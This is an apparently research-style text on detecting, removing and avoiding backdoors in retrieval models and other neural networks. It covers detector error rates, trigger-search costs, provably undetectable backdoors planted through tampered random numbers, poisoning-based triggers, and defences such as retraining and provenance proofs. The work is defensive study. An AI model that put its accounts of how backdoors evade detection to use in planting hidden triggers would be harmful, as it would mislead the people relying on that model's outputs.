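A passed test makes a backdoor less likely. How far the probability falls depends on how often the detector catches backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. The tests on retrievers described so far measure neither rate, but assumed rates can show how far a pass lowers the probability, and how much smaller that drop is when the backdoor's signature is weaker.

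### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 public retrievers have a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of the backdoored retrievers and 10% of the clean ones. Now suppose that someone modifies the retrievers before the test so that the backdoors still work but the detector flags only 30% of the backdoored ones.

| Catch rate | Backdoored models that pass | Clean models that pass | Chance that a passing model has a backdoor |
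|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |

A pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 5% to 0.6% in the first case, but only to 3.9% in the second. The defender can't tell from the pass which case applies.

If the detector flags a share s of backdoored models and a share a of clean ones, a pass multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

(1 − s) / (1 − a)

This factor is 0.11 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. The starting odds matter too. If a checkpoint comes from an anonymous account and the defender thinks there is a 50% chance it has a backdoor, a pass lowers that to 10% with the better detector and 44% with the weaker one.

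A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Passing two independent detectors, both as good as the first, would lower the probability of a backdoor from 5% to less than 0.1%. But detectors may fail on the same models. *BadBone* (2026), which presents an attack on image models that developers reuse for new tasks, tested Neural Cleanse and ABS on six backdoored models. ABS measures how units inside a network respond to different levels of stimulation. Both detectors classified all six models as clean.

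The catch rate also depends on the kind of backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a detector for backdoors that undo a language model's safety training, on six models with backdoors in classification tasks. BEAT worked on a Qwen model that sorts news articles. The paper attributes BEAT's failures to a mismatch between the detector's assumptions and how these backdoors work.

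Measuring a detector's catch rate takes many backdoored models. A detector that flags the only backdoored model in a test might catch as few as 5% of such models, because a detector that poor would still pass one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, it would have to flag 29 out of 29. At the same confidence level, a detector that raises no false alarms on 20 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. These limits apply only to models like those in the test.

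### How many triggers a search can cover

A defender can also try out possible triggers directly. Many dense retrievers, including the one by Karpukhin and colleagues, start from BERT, whose vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. The defender could insert each token into 20 questions whose correct documents they know, and look for tokens that push those documents out of the results almost every time. This might well have exposed the trigger "author", and at an assumed 1,000 queries per second it would take only ten minutes. Longer triggers quickly put an exhaustive search out of reach:

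| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time for 20 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 30,522 | 10 minutes |
| Two tokens in order | About 930 million | 7 months |
| Three tokens in order | About 28 trillion | 18,000 years |

Even the pair of hash signs that Xu, Hua and Xiao used as a trigger is two tokens, because BERT's tokenizer splits punctuation into single characters. Triggers such as grammatical errors are not on the list at all.

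Testing random pairs of tokens can show that few pairs activate a backdoor, but not that none do. Suppose a defender tries 3,000 random pairs and none activates a backdoor. If a share q of all pairs would activate it, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once q exceeds 0.1%. The defender can therefore be fairly confident that no more than 0.1% of pairs activate a backdoor. But 0.1% of the 930 million possible pairs is 930,000, and an attacker needs only one, which the sample would have about a 1 in 310,000 chance of including.

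The same bound is more useful for estimating how often users activate a backdoor by accident. If 3,000 real user questions all return sound results, probably no more than one in 1,000 such questions activates a backdoor, though someone who knows the trigger can still use it at any time.

### What the retriever tests measured

The detection tests by Xu and colleagues compare questions with one another, so they provide neither of the rates in the first calculation. A test of whole models would reduce each retriever's scores to a single number, such as the gap between the highest-scoring questions and the rest, and compare that number across many clean and many backdoored retrievers. Xu and colleagues had only one backdoored checkpoint of each kind.

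The number of triggered questions was also small, especially in the TriviaQA set. Each run used 128 of the 1,000 questions to fit the detector and scored the rest:

| | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered questions in the set | 8 | 30 |
| Average number among the 872 scored | 7 | 26 |
| Expected Δ for a score unrelated to the trigger | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Runs with no triggered question in the fitting sample | About 33% | Under 2% |

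Repeating the test 200 times averages out luck in the choice of fitting sample, but not luck in the choice of questions, because every run draws on the same 1,000 questions. Suppose a detector gives each question a fixed score unrelated to the trigger, and the eight "author" questions happen to rank fairly high, with an AUROC of 65. All 200 runs will then give an AUROC of about 65 and a Δ of about 15. Xu and colleagues note that their standard deviations describe variation between runs, not uncertainty about other questions.

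For a fixed score of this kind, chance produces a Δ above 20 about 5% of the time with eight triggered questions. With 30 questions, the corresponding limit is 10.5. The best results, 44.29 on TriviaQA and 46.53 on MuSiQue for the spectral score, are far above these limits. But the RAP-style score's 11.35 for the untargeted backdoor on MuSiQue is barely above the 10.5 limit. That comparison contains 14 results, from seven detectors and two backdoors, and if all were independent and due to chance, at least one would exceed the limit about half the time.

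Chance can't explain the strongest results, but the subject of the questions might. Xu and colleagues report no detector scores for a clean retriever, which would test this directly, but their results contain some indirect evidence against it. The limited treatment that made the signatures fade lowered the spectral score's Δ on TriviaQA from 44.29 to 16.10. Ordinary retrieval depends on placing questions about similar subjects near one another, so the treatment should have left most of that grouping intact. If it did, the subject of the questions accounts for only a minor part of the original separation. This is only an inference, but a direct test would be easy. A researcher could score the original retriever and check whether the detector separates questions containing "author" from similar ones containing "writer" or "novelist".

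A defender would also need a threshold. For some additional measures, Xu and colleagues use a threshold that 5% of the clean questions exceed, but they find it using the hidden labels of the test questions. A defender would have to set the threshold on other questions that they believe to be clean. If those are mostly about sport and the real queries are mostly about medicine, the false alarm rate could be very different from 5%.

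### How common these gaps are

Incomplete testing is normal in research on backdoor defences. Abad and colleagues counted what the 183 papers in their review report:

| What the papers include | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Source code | About 80% |
| A test against an attacker who adapts to the defence | About 58% |
| The time the defence takes | About 5% |
| A measure of how stealthy the attacks are | 5% (9 papers) |

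Most of the papers also don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, which contradicts their own count of 58%. The count is more reliable, though such tests can vary in how demanding they are.

They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on image classifiers. Many defences that did well on small images failed on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million larger images in 1,000 classes. Only one, MetaSift, kept attack success near zero there while preserving good accuracy. It works on the training data before training begins, so it cannot help someone who has only a downloaded checkpoint.

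Some defences severely reduced accuracy even when there was no backdoor to remove. With no poisoned data, average accuracy on the CIFAR-100 images ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%, depending on the defence. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that better tuning might have improved some results, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would also have trouble tuning the settings.

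They also tested three whole-model detectors, each on ten poisoned classifiers. The detectors caught two of the older kinds of attack, BadNets and AdvDoor, on different networks, but missed successful versions of Narcissus, which leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct. When Abad and colleagues repeated one removal experiment ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half the defences, although accuracy on clean images stayed stable for most of them. One successfully repaired checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work again.

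### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Better testing would narrow these gaps, but some backdoors provably evade every practical detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) define a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results for classifiers that answer yes or no.

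The first result concerns defenders who can send inputs to a model but cannot see its parameters. If one-way functions exist, any classifier can have a backdoor that these defenders cannot detect. One-way functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, a defender cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, however many they try. Seeing inputs that activate the backdoor does not help them make new ones.

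The second result holds even if the defender has all the parameters and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. One is a network that uses random Fourier features, in which a single hidden layer has fixed random weights and only the output layer learns. The attacker trains this network correctly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers used to set the hidden layer. Detecting the backdoor would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

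The spectral signatures method cannot find either of these backdoors unless it solves the underlying mathematical problem. This is consistent with its success against data poisoning, because these backdoors get into the model in a different way.

Neither theorem settles whether backdoors in a downloaded retriever can be detected. The first doesn't apply because the defender has the parameters, although its idea probably extends to a retriever that someone else hosts. The second covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, whereas a retriever such as E5 has many trained layers. Both theorems also concern small numerical changes to an input, but someone typing a question can change only its text. Every practical backdoor in such a retriever may be detectable, but nobody has proved this either.

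Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network as a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. Fine-tuning this network on clean data would leave any backdoor intact, but a defender would notice that training had no effect and could treat that as a warning. It is an open question whether backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the parameters can also survive further training.

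### Backdoors planted through training data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a more encouraging conclusion about backdoors that an attacker plants through the labels of poisoned training data. Kaneko asks whether an attacker can easily plant a rule for recognizing triggers, such as "the question contains 'author'", that a defender cannot feasibly reconstruct.

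An attacker who plants a backdoor by training a model on labelled examples can't use a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from such examples, so a defender with similar examples can typically learn the rule too. Suppose the attacker uses 1,000 examples to train a model that misbehaves on 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs. A defender with 1,000 similar labelled examples can run the same training procedure and classify an input as a trigger whenever the resulting model misbehaves on it. This classifier typically has the same error rates as the attacker's model.

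Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Other experiments used three attacks from earlier research. The attacker and the defender had the same number of examples. Accuracy is the average of the accuracy on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing gives 50%:

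| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The models learned most of the training examples for the hard rule, with 82% to 87% accuracy, but this accuracy did not carry over to new examples.

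A defender's weak point is the need for labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko tried to obtain them by using PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and checking how the backdoored model responded. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to be present. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

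The argument probably extends to targeted retriever backdoors, because it works for any training procedure as long as the defender can see whether the backdoor has activated. With a targeted backdoor, they can check whether the promoted passage appears. An untargeted backdoor has no single output to check, so the defender would first need to know which documents each question should retrieve.

Kaneko's theorem also does not address whether a defender can detect or remove a backdoor. It excludes attackers who edit the parameters directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or design the training inputs around a secret key. Someone who downloads a checkpoint doesn't know which of these methods an attacker might have used. Xu and colleagues planted their backdoors with poisoned examples, but they assume an attacker who can change the parameters in any way.

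### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor even if it is undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands without first checking them for germs. To get the answer for one input, its methods run the suspect model on other inputs and calculate the answer from the outputs.

Suppose the correct answers follow the rule y = 2x + 1, and the model is right about most inputs, but a backdoor makes it answer 100 when x = 3. The defender queries the model on two random inputs, say 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The straight line through these points gives 7 at x = 3, the correct answer. One of the random inputs could be corrupted, so the defender repeats the procedure several times and takes the median. The attacker can't defeat this procedure without corrupting so many inputs that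 an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the problem.

The general method works the same way with many input variables. It chooses pairs of random points that lie on a line with the input, so that each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space. The proof requires no assumption about how the backdoor works. The defender doesn't need the model's parameters, only a modest number of labelled examples to check that the model is accurate on average.

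The proof makes strong assumptions about the task. The correct answers must nearly follow a linear function, and the defender must know how the inputs are distributed. Small errors also grow with the number of input variables, n. To guarantee an answer within δ of the correct one, the basic method needs a model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). With 768 variables, the length of the vectors used by Karpukhin and colleagues, an answer within 0.1 would require a model accurate to about 0.0000065. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have a version in which errors grow more slowly, for tasks where the noise in the correct answers is harmless, and another version for polynomials. For certain functions of yes-or-no variables, including shallow decision trees, they can produce a complete clean model.

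None of this applies to a text retriever, because nobody knows a simple formula that predicts the right document for one question from the right documents for two unrelated ones. There is also no obvious way to choose two random questions that lie on a line with "Who is the author of *Dracula*?"

A looser version of the idea would be to ask several paraphrases of a question and combine the results. If the trigger is an odd word that doesn't affect the meaning, most paraphrases will drop it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a similar defence, which averages a model's answers over slightly altered inputs, and proved that it works if the alterations are much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that the model gives the same wrong answer to every altered version. Paraphrasing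 has a similar weakness when the trigger is part of the meaning. If a backdoor responds to questions about authors, most ways of asking who wrote *Dracula* may still activate it. Xu and colleagues did not test paraphrasing as a defence.

### What a cleaning claim should report

Without a proof, a claim that a method cleans retrievers has to rest on tests with known backdoors. The people applying the method should not know the triggers. One team could plant the backdoors and give the checkpoints to a second team, which would return a single repaired version of each. The first team would measure triggered F1 only after receiving the repaired versions, so the second team couldn't use that score to choose among them. Xu and colleagues picked the version with the best triggered F1, which could make a partly successful method look more reliable than it is.

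Researchers should run their detectors and measure triggered F1 on the same checkpoint, before and after treatment. Otherwise, a paper could report a lower detector score from one model and a successful repair from another, and readers wouldn't know whether both results occur in the same model. Xu and colleagues also call for testing detection and removal jointly. In agentic search, the measurements should include the resources each search uses. The strongest version of their search-prolonging backdoor increased the length of the final text by 81% to 87% and the time to an answer by 80% to 126%. A treatment could restore the answers and still leave the operator paying for many unnecessary searches.

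A clean retriever should go through the same treatment and detectors as the backdoored one. If the treatment lowers a detector's score by 15 points on both, the drop is not evidence that the treatment removed the backdoor. Testing the clean retriever also shows how much the treatment lowers ordinary retrieval quality and how often the detector raises false alarms. The paper should set the detection threshold on separate questions and report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 5%.

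The backdoors should differ in ways that matter to the defence. Three single-word triggers test much the same thing. A better set would include a targeted and an untargeted backdoor, one triggered by a phrase, one triggered by a grammatical pattern, and one created by editing the parameters. At least one attack should come from someone who knows the defence and has tried to evade it. Repeating the treatment with different random seeds would show whether a good result was luck.

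Finally, the treated and clean retrievers should both receive the same further training, including a run with a few poisoned examples, because two treatments of the image models could look equally good until the models were trained further.

These tests would take a lot of computation, because every change to the document encoder requires encoding the whole document collection again to build a new index. Xu and colleagues saved 18 treated versions of the retriever in their purification tests. With 21 million passages in the collection, indexing it for every version would require nearly 380 million passage encodings for one encoder and two backdoors.

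Even a method that did well on all of these tests would not guarantee that a particular downloaded retriever is free of backdoors. The tests would measure how often the method removes the kinds of backdoors researchers have planted, and a defender would have to judge whether an unknown backdoor is likely to be similar.

### Starting from a trusted model

A defender can replace a suspect retriever instead of cleaning it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough data can discard a suspect model and train a new one, so a removal method is useful only if it takes far fewer resources than retraining. Training a retriever from scratch takes a lot of resources, but a defender may have a trusted older or more general retriever to fine-tune instead.

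Fine-tuning a trusted model of the same size on the same data would take about as much computation as the clean fine-tuning that failed to repair the backdoored E5, and both require a new index.

The defender does lose whatever the suspect retriever learned from data they don't have. The two retrievers used by Xu and colleagues give only a rough idea of how much this might matter, because they differ in more than their training. E5 came already trained for agentic search, while Contriever received one epoch of training on clean data for the same purpose. If the baseline scores include that epoch, as seems likely, Contriever's F1 was 0.4 to 4.5 points below E5's. By comparison, an active trigger lowered F1 by about 19 to 31 points in the untargeted attacks, though only on questions that contained it. Giving up a few points on every question makes sense if the defender expects someone to use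 a trigger or if a single manipulated answer could do serious harm.

Retraining can still produce a backdoored retriever, because the trusted checkpoint may have an unnoticed backdoor and the new training data may contain poisoned examples. But a defender who has the training data can at least inspect it and use detectors that require it.

Records of a model's provenance can help a defender decide what to trust. The simplest is a digital signature on the checkpoint, which shows that the file is the one the publisher released. Signing takes almost no effort and protects against someone replacing the file, but not against a dishonest publisher or one whose training data was poisoned. A fuller record would list the starting checkpoint, data, code and random seeds so that someone else could repeat the training. Repeating it takes as much computation as the original training, and small differences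 between computers may keep the results from matching exactly.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss a stronger option, in which the trainer supplies a mathematical proof of having run the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those is enough to plant one of their undetectable backdoors. The customer could supply these numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This option also suits a company that rents out computing power better than one paid for its expertise, since the customer has to specify the training procedure in advance.

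Such a proof would rule out direct edits to the parameters and tampering with the random numbers, two of the routes that Kaneko's theorem excludes. It would not rule out poisoned data. If a backdoor got in through the training labels, a defender with enough triggered examples could then reconstruct the rule that activates it.
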